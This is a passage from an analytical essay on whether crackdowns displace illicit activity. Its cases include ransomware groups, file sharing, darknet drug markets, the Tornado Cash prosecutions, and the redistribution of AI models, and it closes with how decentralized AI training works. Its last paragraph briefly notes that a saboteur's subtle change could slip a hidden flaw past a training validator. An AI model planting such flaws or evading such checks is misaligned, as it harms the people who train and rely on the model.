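Evil Corp, another Russian group, has the longest record. The United States indicted its leader and imposed sanctions in December 2019, which made it illegal for American victims to pay. Members responded by renaming their software and then by using other groups' tools. CyberInsider's *New crackdown on LockBit ransomware results in multiple arrests* describes how British investigators identified one member, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, in October 2024 as a LockBit affiliate known as "Beverley". He had continued working in ransomware even though sanctions had led the group to give up its brand and LockBit took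 a 20 percent commission on whatever he earned through it.

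## When does a crackdown push activity into forms that are harder to reach?

Evil Corp's switch to other groups' software is an example of displacement, in which an activity moves to another place, method or group after a crackdown. People who think displacement defeats most crackdowns usually compare crime to a squeezed balloon, as Bowen does, or to a hydra, the monster that grew two heads for each one Hercules cut off. The balloon comparison implies that a crackdown moves crime without reducing it, while the hydra comparison implies that a crackdown increases crime, so the government would have done better to leave it alone.

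Street drug dealing can show each kind of displacement. Dealers may move a few blocks away (a change of place) or switch from street corners to phone orders from people they know (a change of method). If the police jail them, newcomers may take over the corner (a change of actor). The change of method often causes police the most trouble, because a dealer who sells only to people he knows is much harder to watch.

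Criminologists have also found the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls near a crackdown as well as inside it. Offenders may not know where the extra policing ends, or may decide that the next-best target is not worth the effort.

### What criminologists have counted

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier by changing a place or target, for example with better locks. Of 574 checks for side effects, 26 percent found displacement, meaning that crime moved, and 27 percent found diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the program's targets. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the program achieved.

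Crime might also move farther than most of these researchers looked. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), a review of measures covering larger areas, pooled 20 studies and found no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

Displacement is therefore far from automatic, but the counts are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations online, warns that many had designs too weak to support confident conclusions. Researchers mostly checked whether crime had moved to nearby places, and found signs of this in 23 percent of those checks. They checked much less often whether offenders had switched to different targets, but found signs of this 33 percent of the time. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security threat research center CREST, notes that this gap matters for terrorism,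 which depends heavily on the choice of targets and tactics.

Burglary may also be a poor guide to crime online. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. A burglar who moves has to learn a new neighborhood, but a customer of a closed website may need only a new web address.

### When displacement cancels the gain

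Suppose the harm from some activity is 1 before a crackdown. The crackdown removes a share r of the activity, and a share d of what it removed reappears in a new form. Each unit of the new form is h times as harmful as the old. The harm that remains is

1 − r + r × d × h

If r = 0.6, the results are:

| Share that reappears | New form equally harmful (h = 1) | Twice as harmful (h = 2) | Three times as harmful (h = 3) |
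|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| d = 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| d = 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.48 | 2.02 |

A government gains nothing from a crackdown if half of the activity it stops reappears in a form that is twice as harmful. The break-even point is d × h = 1, where d is the share of the stopped activity that reappears and h is how harmful the new form is relative to the old one. This holds whatever the size of the crackdown. If d × h is above 1, a bigger crackdown does more net harm.

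Diffusion of benefits reduces the activity that the crackdown did not touch. If that activity falls by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.36, the middle entry in the table falls from 1.00 to 0.96.

A new form that is harder to police can also cause trouble later, even if it is no more harmful today. In the case that leaves 0.70, 0.4 is in the old form and 0.3 is in the new one. If nothing reappears this time, a second crackdown that removes 60 percent of both leaves 0.28. If it removes only 10 percent of the new form, it leaves 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.43.

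### File sharing after Napster

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but the list of who had what was kept on Napster's own servers. Record companies sued in December 1999, and Napster went offline in July 2001 after losing in court.

Its successors depended less on a central server. Gnutella, released in March 2000, passed each search from one user's computer to the next. BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in July 2001, cut a large file into pieces that downloaders traded among themselves. From 2005, BitTorrent users could also find one another without a central server.

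The lawsuits probably weren't the main reason these designs were invented. Gnutella appeared while Napster was still running, and Cohen wanted an efficient way to distribute large files. But the lawsuits helped determine which designs lasted. Grokster and LimeWire, two companies that distributed file-sharing software, closed after court defeats in 2005 and 2010, while BitTorrent remained in use.

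Police had no more success against the groups that first put pirated films and software online. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, describe an earlier study of several large international operations against them. The study found no significant change afterward in the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

Decentralization had drawbacks for the people who wanted the files. Early Gnutella searches were slow and missed a lot, and later networks filled up with mislabeled files, some planted on behalf of the record labels. BitTorrent was fast for popular files but had no search of its own, so people relied on websites such as The Pirate Bay. Swedish police seized that site's servers in May 2006, and it was back within three days. BitTorrent was harder to shut down, but it shows each downloader's internet address to the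 others sharing a file, which made it easier for copyright owners to identify people and sue them.

### Online drug markets

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was a website where people bought drugs with Bitcoin. It used Tor, which hides the locations of websites and their visitors. The FBI closed it in October 2013. Over the next six weeks, the number of dealers doubled on one rival, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep. Later that year, Sheep's administrator disappeared with about $100 million of its users' money.

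ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues used Bitcoin records to study 24 market closures up to 2019 in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019). Police raids caused nine of them, administrators who ran off with the money caused twelve, and three markets closed voluntarily. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, 85 percent of the users who would normally have kept trading were active on another market. Those who didn't move were mostly small customers, whose median trade in the data was $387, against $3,883 for those who moved.

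Operation Onymous, in November 2014, had a longer effect. Police from 17 countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that sales also fell for about nine weeks on Agora and Evolution, two large markets that the police had not touched. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits and find a similar effect in street crime. But sales then rebounded to about twice their earlier level, and prices never rose noticeably.

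Only 6 percent of the dealers who had sold solely on the closed markets turned up on Agora or Evolution within four weeks, and 8 percent within twelve. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni tracked dealers by name, so they would have missed anyone who came back under a new one. ElBahrawy and colleagues tracked payments and counted buyers as well as dealers, which may explain why the Bitcoin data show quick migration.

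Theft by a market's administrators may have driven away more online drug dealers than a police operation did. According to *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, which covers 39 markets, the number of dealer names fell by 627 after the police operation Onymous and by 910 after the Evolution market closed in 2015, when its administrators took their customers' money.

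### Why Hansa did more damage

In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, then one of the larger darknet markets, and ran it for 27 days. In early July the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa. The Dutch police had switched off Hansa's encryption of private messages. They watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018). The two agencies announced both operations on July 20.

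The trap was possible because displaced users are fairly predictable. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that about two-thirds of those who moved after a closure chose the same new market, usually the biggest. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* similarly reports that the earlier movements of stolen-data sellers between markets predicted where they went after a police operation.

van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, examined 220 dealers who joined a surviving market, Dream, that July and August. About half had come from AlphaBay alone, 2 percent from Hansa alone, and 8 percent from both. The other 40 percent had no traceable past. Some were probably beginners, but others had apparently thrown away their old names and the encryption keys that proved who they were. An established dealer who does this also loses his reviews and regular customers, so the police had imposed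 a cost on people they never arrested.

The 2 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because few newcomers would have come from Hansa in any case. Hansa had about 3,600 dealers at its height, according to WIRED, while the US authorities counted 40,000 on AlphaBay. The timing is more persuasive, because the number of newcomers without a past kept rising just after the Hansa announcement, when arrivals from Hansa stopped.

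Chua (2021) tested the effect on trust by measuring how much a dealer's reputation was worth, since nervous buyers should prefer dealers with long records. Reputation became more valuable after police secretly ran the Hansa market, but not after an ordinary takedown. An ordinary takedown only requires buyers to find another market, whereas Hansa also made them wonder whether the police were running the new one.

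The damage did not end the trade. Dream nearly doubled its users to about 20,000 during 2017, and total sales on dark web markets passed $1.5 billion for the first time in 2020. People also got better at recovering. When police closed the Archetyp market in 2025, a popular forum quickly filled with advice on shutting down accounts and setting up new identities, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*.

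### Trading without a market

Some buyers and dealers stop using dark web markets and trade directly with each other. In *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2021) found that users of 40 markets sent each other $30 billion over nearly ten years, compared with $3.8 billion sent to the markets. The comparison exaggerates direct drug sales because Bitcoin records don't show whether a payment bought drugs, something else or nothing.

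About 138,000 pairs of users, only 1.7 percent of all pairs, kept paying each other over time. When a market closed, trade within other pairs collapsed, but these stable pairs kept trading almost as before.

However, police action does not seem to have created most of these pairs. About 37,000 users had apparently met a stable partner while both were active on the same market. Closing a market therefore removes a place where such pairs form, but does little to existing ones.

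Direct trade is harder to police, but buyers lose the protections of a market, which usually offers reviews and holds the payment until the goods arrive. They have to trust the dealer instead, which may be why so few buyer-dealer pairs last. Software can replace some of these protections. After Operation Onymous, market users discussed decentralized systems such as OpenBazaar, which connected buyers and sellers without a central site. OpenBazaar never attracted much trade, and the company behind it closed in 2021.

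### AI models that come back

AI models can spread the way pirated music does. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly on BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

Models also reappear after a hub or developer removes them. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, and users put another copy on the same site. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

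Of these, only LLaMA's weights moved to a decentralized system. The Civitai models moved from one company's servers to another's, where a government could demand their removal again. The cases also show that copies survived, but not how many people kept using them. Every removal breaks links and instructions, and casual users may give up, as the small customers of the drug markets did. Far fewer people used Tornado Cash after the United States sanctioned it in 2022, although the software kept running.

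### Would strict rules feed decentralized AI?

Some opponents of strict rules for large AI developers argue that the rules would drive researchers and users to decentralized projects, which governments could not supervise. There is little direct evidence for this, because few governments have imposed rules strict enough to test it. Prime Intellect faced no such rules when it trained INTELLECT-1, a decentralized project, in 2024.

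In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the use of tools for getting around such blocks rose, which suggests that many Italians were still trying to reach a large company's product. People might have looked harder for alternatives if the block had been permanent.

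A ban on a model that is already public is much more likely to backfire than a rule that stops a large company from training a new leading model. Such training takes scarce chips and a great deal of money, so decentralized projects might replace only a small part of the company's work. If they replaced a tenth (d = 0.1), their models would have to be ten times as harmful before the rule did more harm than good. The company might also move to a country with looser rules, which could be easier than splitting the work among strangers. Copying a public model costs almost nothing, so d could be close to 1, and a ban would then do more harm than good if the copies were even slightly more dangerous than the original, for example because nobody updated their safeguards.

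Users of decentralized AI would also give something up. Computers that train a model over the internet spend much of their time waiting for one another, so the same money usually buys a weaker model. People who run a copied model at home need suitable hardware and may get slower answers than from a company's service. They also have to trust the stranger who uploaded it, unless they can check the file against a digital fingerprint that the original developer published. Many drug buyers have risked another police raid or theft on a central market rather than give up its conveniences. Most AI users have much less to fear from a company's service and would probably be at least as reluctant to leave it.

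## Can the authors of self-running software be punished? The Tornado Cash cases

Police could close an online drug market by seizing its servers or arresting its administrators. Part of Tornado Cash, a mixer that hides where cryptocurrency came from, runs without either. Three programmers, Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, launched Tornado Cash in August 2019, and governments have since acted against both them and the software.

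### The parts nobody runs and the parts somebody does

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. The ledger shows addresses rather than names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can see that person's other payments. Tornado Cash runs on the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is Ether. The American appeals judge Don Willett explains in detail how Tornado Cash works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

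Someone who wants to hide 100 Ether sends it to a pool that accepts only deposits of exactly that amount. Other pools take 0.1, 1 or 10 Ether. Because all deposits in a pool are the same size, an observer can't use the amounts to match deposits to withdrawals. The depositor receives a secret code and later uses it to withdraw 100 Ether to a new address. A cryptographic proof confirms that the code is valid without revealing which deposit it came from. If five people have each deposited 100 Ether, an observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from.

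Every withdrawal requires a network fee, and a user who sends Ether to the new address to cover it creates the link he wanted to avoid. Relayers solve this by paying the fee themselves and deducting it, plus a commission, from the withdrawal.

The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that anyone can run. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the ability to change them. Other parts of Tornado Cash still depended on people.

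| Part | What it does | Who could change it after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Take in and pay out Ether | Nobody |
| Website | Gives ordinary users an easy way to reach the pools | The developers, at least in part |
| Relayers | Pay network fees for users | Independent operators |
| Relayer registry | Lists relayers and collects a fee from them | Holders of a token called TORN, by vote |

Even the Tornado Cash website was hard to take down. The Court of East Brabant (2024), which tried Pertsev, noted that the site's files had been hosted since May 2020 on a network with no central location.

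### Can a government sanction a program?

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury's main concern was the Lazarus Group, North Korean state hackers who steal cryptocurrency to pay for weapons programs. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, but that was roughly everything the mixer had processed. Dutch and American prosecutors each later alleged that a little over $1 billion had been laundered.

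Six users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. A federal district judge sided with the Treasury, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed on November 26, 2024.

The case depended on the meaning of "property". The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out, which nobody can do with the pools. The Treasury replied that its regulations also cover contracts and services, but the court answered that a contract needs two parties and a service involves human effort, whereas the pools are a tool. The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Willett pointed out that a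 vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

The ruling covers only the unalterable contracts, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an organization that the Treasury could sanction. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) explains that contracts someone can still update remain exposed to sanctions. Congress could also widen the law, and Willett came close to inviting it to do so.

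The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025, and the law firm Willkie (2025) connects the removal to the ruling. In April, the district court barred the Treasury from enforcing the original designation.

### What the sanctions changed

The sanctions had no effect on the pools themselves. Willett observed that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. But companies connected to the pools reacted within days. GitHub, which hosted the project's code, removed it and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze about $75,000 of it inside the contracts. It could do this because the digital dollar, unlike Ether, has an issuer.

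Chainalysis estimated that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the announcement. In a 2024 study, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an immediate and lasting drop in the number of transactions and the variety of users. This was a large effect for a measure that could not stop the program from running. The drop probably also made the mixer less useful to criminals, who hide their deposits among those of other users. Nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 were tied to laundering. If a pool of 100 deposits had the same proportion and every lawful user left, a thief would have about 25 deposits to hide among instead of 100.

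The New York Fed study also looked at block builders, the firms that assemble transactions into the blocks added to Ethereum every 12 seconds. Some left out Tornado Cash payments and others did not, and a small number of holdouts processed most of them. Partial compliance only causes a delay. If a share c of blocks excludes a payment, the sender waits on average

12 / (1 − c) seconds

The wait is one minute if 80 percent of blocks exclude the payment, and 20 minutes if 99 percent do. A thief with millions to launder can wait 20 minutes. In practice the delay was shorter, averaging about 16 seconds in August 2022 and 29 seconds in November, according to a team led by Anton Wahrstätter.

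GitHub's ban did not last either. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted copies of the code for teaching and research. In September 2022 the Treasury said that people could copy and discuss the code as long as they did not use it to move money, and GitHub restored it.

Some money returned to Tornado Cash while the sanctions were still in force. Deposits in the first half of 2024 were close to $2 billion, more than in all of 2023, although part of the increase reflects a higher Ether price. The Lazarus Group also returned. It had been using another mixer, Sinbad, until police seized that service in November 2023. United Nations monitors then reported that North Korea had laundered $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024. This was displacement, as described in the previous section, and users could always return because the pools could not be altered.

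The effect of lifting the sanctions is harder to measure. The price of Ether more than doubled between March and August 2025, so the dollar value of the funds held in Tornado Cash would have risen even without new deposits. North Korean hackers had also just stolen about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and they moved most of it through other services, although they could have used Tornado Cash.

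### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, two days after the American sanctions. On May 14, 2024, a court found him guilty of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. It also confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Dutch judiciary's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024).

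The prosecutors traced 535,809 Ether, worth about $1.2 billion, to 36 thefts. One theft accounted for 175,100 Ether, which would take at least 1,751 deposits in the largest pool.

Pertsev never held any of this money, and his lawyers argued that only the users had laundered it. The Court of East Brabant rejected this argument because, under Dutch law, acquiring or transferring criminal money requires some control over it, but concealing its origin does not. The court found that Tornado Cash concealed the money's origin automatically, and that the three founders were responsible for what the software did because they had designed it, launched it and acted as its management.

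The defence also argued that nobody could stop criminals from using unalterable contracts. The judges replied that Pertsev had chosen to build them that way, and that he should have included a means of acting against abuse if he had wanted one. They added that he had learned of the thefts through chat groups and kept improving the software until his arrest, each time making it more anonymous.

Later technology gives the judges' point some support. In 2025 another team launched Privacy Pools, a mixer that an early Tornado Cash contributor helped design. It lets honest users prove that their money does not come from known thefts. But its launch in 2025 does not prove that Pertsev could have built something similar in 2019.

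Pertsev appealed within two days, according to CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict* (2024). Some of the strongest criticism of the judgment concerns what he knew. Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), a commentary from a Dutch law firm, argues that the judgment does not settle how specific his knowledge had to be, or whether he had it at the time of each act. For example, if he read about a theft in March, that may count against an update he wrote in April but not one he wrote in February.

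Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects to the idea that a program can launder money. In *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, an account of a 2026 panel from the DeFi Education Fund, an industry lobby group, she compares him to a carmaker, which nobody prosecutes when robbers escape in one of its cars. But the court faulted Pertsev for designing a product that suited criminals and improving it while he watched them use it, which weakens the comparison. De Boer has a stronger point when she asks whether an author who cannot change his code should answer forever for what strangers do with it. Like Khoroshev after his indictment, such an author gains nothing by retiring. A threat of punishment can influence him only before he gives up control, or over the parts he still runs.

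The website is therefore central to the appeal. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal*, relying on a programmer who attended a preliminary hearing, reports that prosecutors had said most transactions went through it. Their evidence was 123 records from a single relayer over one week. The bigger problem with this evidence is that one relayer's customers are not a random sample, and experienced hackers may well have avoided the website. The small number of records matters less, since a random sample of that size would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. The defence also disputes how investigators traced the stolen money.

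Pertsev left custody in early 2025 to prepare his case. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not set a date, and the panel's moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

### Roman Storm's split verdict

American police arrested Storm in August 2023. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* lists the three conspiracy charges he faced: money laundering, operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, and violating sanctions by keeping Tornado Cash going after August 2022. US prosecutors also charged Semenov, who was abroad, and the Treasury sanctioned him. The Van Loon ruling does not bar these sanctions, because Semenov is a person.

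In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed business charge, which carries up to five years in prison. After five days the jurors could not agree on the other two charges, which carry up to 20 years each, so prosecutors can try him again on those.

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to throw out the conviction. At a hearing in April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that could be a crime. "You were better off before you started talking," she told him, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In their written argument, the prosecutors stressed that Storm had kept updating the service and had collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it.

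The defence relies on *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision of March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. The justices held that knowing about the piracy did not make the provider liable. It would have been liable only if it had intended the piracy, for example by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it. Cox was a civil copyright case, and prosecutors say it bears "no resemblance" to Storm's. Yet it seems odd to require more proof to make a company pay damages than to send a programmer to prison. Even if Failla applied the Cox test, Storm could lose. The Dutch judges thought that Tornado Cash suited criminals by design, and an American jury that agreed might find that it was tailored to crime.

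Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that the two sides barely discussed the First Amendment at the hearing, although the defence says that a conviction would criminalize publishing software. Even if the code itself is protected speech, collecting fees and maintaining a website look more like running a business. The Treasury drew much the same line in 2022, when it allowed people to copy the code but not to use it.

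Failla had not ruled by August 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*, she has scheduled a second trial on the other two charges for April 26, 2027, more than 20 months after the first verdict.

### The Samourai pleas and a change of policy

The founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, had a weaker defense than Storm. Their app let people hold and mix Bitcoin without giving up control of it, much as Tornado Cash does with Ether. But the mixing depended on a central server that Samourai ran, and the service stopped when police seized the company's servers in April 2024. The founders had also advertised to criminals and once publicly welcomed Russian oligarchs as new users.

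In July 2025 both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and prosecutors dropped a laundering charge with a maximum of 20 years. In November Rodriguez received five years, the most the law allowed, and Hill received four. Because they pleaded guilty, no court decided whether an app that never holds its users' money is a money transmitter. Officials at the Treasury bureau that licenses such businesses had told prosecutors in 2023 that it probably was not.

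| Developer | What he still ran | Evidence of knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Sterlingov, Bitcoin Fog | The whole service, which held users' money | Ran it himself for years | Convicted in 2024; upheld on appeal |
| Rodriguez and Hill, Samourai | The server that coordinated mixing | Advertised to criminals | Pleas; five and four years |
| Storm, Tornado Cash | Website and updates | Knew that sanctioned hackers used it | Guilty on one charge; two undecided |
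| Pertsev, Tornado Cash | Website and updates | Chat groups discussed the thefts | 64 months; appeal pending |

The clearest American result came in a case where the operator controlled the whole mixer. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld Sterlingov's conviction and accepted the tracing evidence that tied him to Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

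Meanwhile, the Justice Department had become much more lenient toward developers. In April 2025 the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for the acts of their users or for unwitting breaches of regulations. The New York prosecutors then dropped the part of the charge against Storm about missing licenses but kept the part about knowingly moving criminal money. After the verdict another senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not approve new charges of this kind over software that is truly decentralized and only automates payments between users. Even so, the New York prosecutors asked to retry Storm, and a judge sent the Samourai founders to prison.

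The new policy gives developers weak assurance because it is a statement by officials, not a law, and a later administration could withdraw it. Prosecutors usually have at least five years to bring federal charges, so a developer who relies on the policy today could still be charged if a less friendly government takes office within that time.

### Did other developers take notice?

None of these prosecutions stopped the Tornado Cash pools, so their value as deterrence depends on their effect on other developers. There is some evidence of such an effect. About a week after the Samourai arrests, the company behind Wasabi, a rival Bitcoin wallet, announced that it would shut down its mixing server. Another company withdrew its Phoenix wallet from American app stores and brought it back in April 2025, the month of Blanche's memo. Neither company was on trial, and the timing of Phoenix's return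 suggests that its owners had been responding to the legal risk.

Even these cases show that deterring a company may achieve little. Other people soon set up servers for Wasabi users, and anonymous programmers revived Samourai's code under a new name.

Phoenix was not a mixer, and many Americans used it lawfully. Its makers still withdrew it for a year because they could not tell whether prosecutors would treat them as a money transmitter, which shows the harm vague rules can do. De Boer and the other speakers on her panel predict that legal uncertainty will drive programmers out of Europe. They have an interest in saying so, but Phoenix's makers reacted to uncertainty in the same way.

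### What an author of AI training software should expect

No court has tried anyone for writing software that trains AI models over the internet. The mixer cases suggest that the legal risk would depend on what the author did after publishing it. Storm's prosecutors conceded that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, and the Dutch judges emphasized that Pertsev kept improving it for years. An author who posts training code and has no further involvement is therefore fairly safe. Someone who runs the coordinating server, takes a share of the payments and receives reports that a model is helping criminals is in a legal position much closer to that of the Samourai founders.

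Prosecutors would still have a harder task than in the mixer cases. Since training a model is usually legal, they would need a new law or proof that the developer knowingly helped commit a specific crime. They would also have weaker evidence, because a model that someone downloads and runs at home leaves no public record of its use, whereas Ethereum's public ledger let investigators connect Tornado Cash to 36 named thefts.

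Tying liability to control also encourages developers to give up control. An American developer who wants to keep his software off the sanctions list now has a reason to make it unalterable. An AI developer might likewise publish a model's weights partly to avoid having to police its users, and would then be unable to fix a dangerous fault. The Dutch approach avoids this problem by holding the author responsible for choosing an irreversible design, but it also exposes authors who meant no harm to liability.

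A clearer rule would impose the duty on developers before they take the irreversible step. A legislature could, for instance, require developers of models above a stated capability level to test them for specified dangers before releasing the weights, and exempt developers whose models pass from punishment for what strangers do later. A developer could then avoid the penalty by complying, which Pertsev could no longer do for the pools once he had given up the power to change them.

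## How does decentralized AI training work, and where can it be pressed?

A duty to test a model before releasing it works only if somebody can carry it out. When people train a model together over the internet, that might be a company, whoever runs a particular server or, in theory, nobody.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization trains a model across several distant data centers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and other large companies will probably do the same because it is hard to get enough electricity to a single site. Governments can regulate such a company much as they regulate any other. In decentralized training, outsiders contribute the computers. Kryś and colleagues reserve the term for projects with no central coordinator, and they concluded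 in 2025 that nobody had fully achieved this. Many people use the term for any training run on independently owned computers. This looser meaning is more useful for deterrence, because a coordinator, where there is one, is the first person a government would want to threaten.

### Averaging many copies

At each step of training, a language model predicts the next word fragment, or token, in some text, and the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. When thousands of chips work on one model, they normally combine their adjustments after every step. This takes special cables that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, roughly a thousand times as much as an ordinary internet connection.

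Most decentralized projects therefore combine their work less often and send much less of it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they believe was the largest run of this kind up to then. It worked in rounds:

1. Every participant, or peer, starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each peer trains its copy on its own share of the text for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
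3. Each peer subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find out what changed.
4. It compresses that change and uploads it.
5. Every peer downloads the others' changes, averages them and subtracts the average from the weights it had at the start of the round. The copies are now identical again.

The model has 72 billion weights, so an uncompressed change to them would fill about 288 gigabytes. The software splits the change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a factor of about 146, and the whole file to about 2 gigabytes.

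Discarding 98 percent of the numbers for good would damage the model, so each peer keeps a record of what it has not yet sent:

sent = compress(change + 0.95 × unsent)

next unsent = change + 0.95 × unsent − sent

If one weight shifts by 0.2 every round, too little to make the top 64, the unsent amount grows to 0.39 in the second round and 0.57 in the third, and keeps growing until it is large enough to send.

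The exchange took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. Prime Intellect's 2024 model, INTELLECT-1, was one-seventh the size but needed 8.3 minutes per exchange. Lidin and colleagues give each peer's download speed as at most 500 megabits per second. That seems inconsistent with their other figures, since downloading a 2-gigabyte file from each of 19 other peers would take about ten minutes at that speed. The real connections probably carried four gigabits per second or more, which data centers have but most homes don't.

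### Giving each participant a slice

A peer in Covenant-72B needed a machine big enough to train the whole model, but a model can instead be split across machines. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts the stack into seven slices. A program called a trainer sends a passage of text to a computer that holds the first slice, passes the output to one that holds the second, and so on to the seventh, which calculates the error. The corrections then travel back through the same computers in reverse order. Several computers hold each slice, so the trainer can skip one that has gone offline.

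Each handover between slices sends 5,120 numbers per token. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, that is about 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Avraham and colleagues designed their model so that about 51 numbers per token carry the same information, which cuts the time to about 0.03 seconds. Computers that hold the same slice also average their weights with each other. They average only 5 percent of the weights every 20 steps, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

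Larger models should suit this method better. Doubling the 5,120 doubles the traffic between slices but quadruples the computation inside each one, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the connection. However, Avraham and colleagues tested only two sizes, with about 1 billion and 8.6 billion weights.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes letting each computer train its slice of the model toward its own goal, so that it doesn't have to wait for the others. Six workers inside a single server reached an error of 1.385, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training, and a run over the public internet reached 1.81. These models were tiny, and a coordinator still averaged the updates.

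### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, a model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text. Each peer had to supply at least eight B200s, a powerful Nvidia data-center chip, and a server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. The software counted the work of at most 20 peers per round, so a full round used at least 160 of these chips. On average, about 17 peers counted per round, and at least 70 took part at some point.

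INTELLECT-1's organizers had admitted only contributors they approved. Covenant AI let anyone join, so it needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. A program called a validator applied a peer's change to the model and measured the error on a small sample of text before and after. It then compared the improvement on text assigned to that peer with the improvement on text assigned to others. A peer that had done its own training should improve the model more on its own text. If the change helped more on other peers' text, the peer had probably copied someone else's work, so it received a negative score. The validator chose the best-scoring changes to average into the model. About 24 peers submitted work in a typical round, and the changes from seven or eight of them were left out.

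The validator also makes sabotage harder. A government agent could join as easily as anyone else, but the validator would usually reject a change that made the model worse. The software also scales each change so that no single peer can dominate the average. A subtler change that improves ordinary predictions while adding a hidden flaw might get through.

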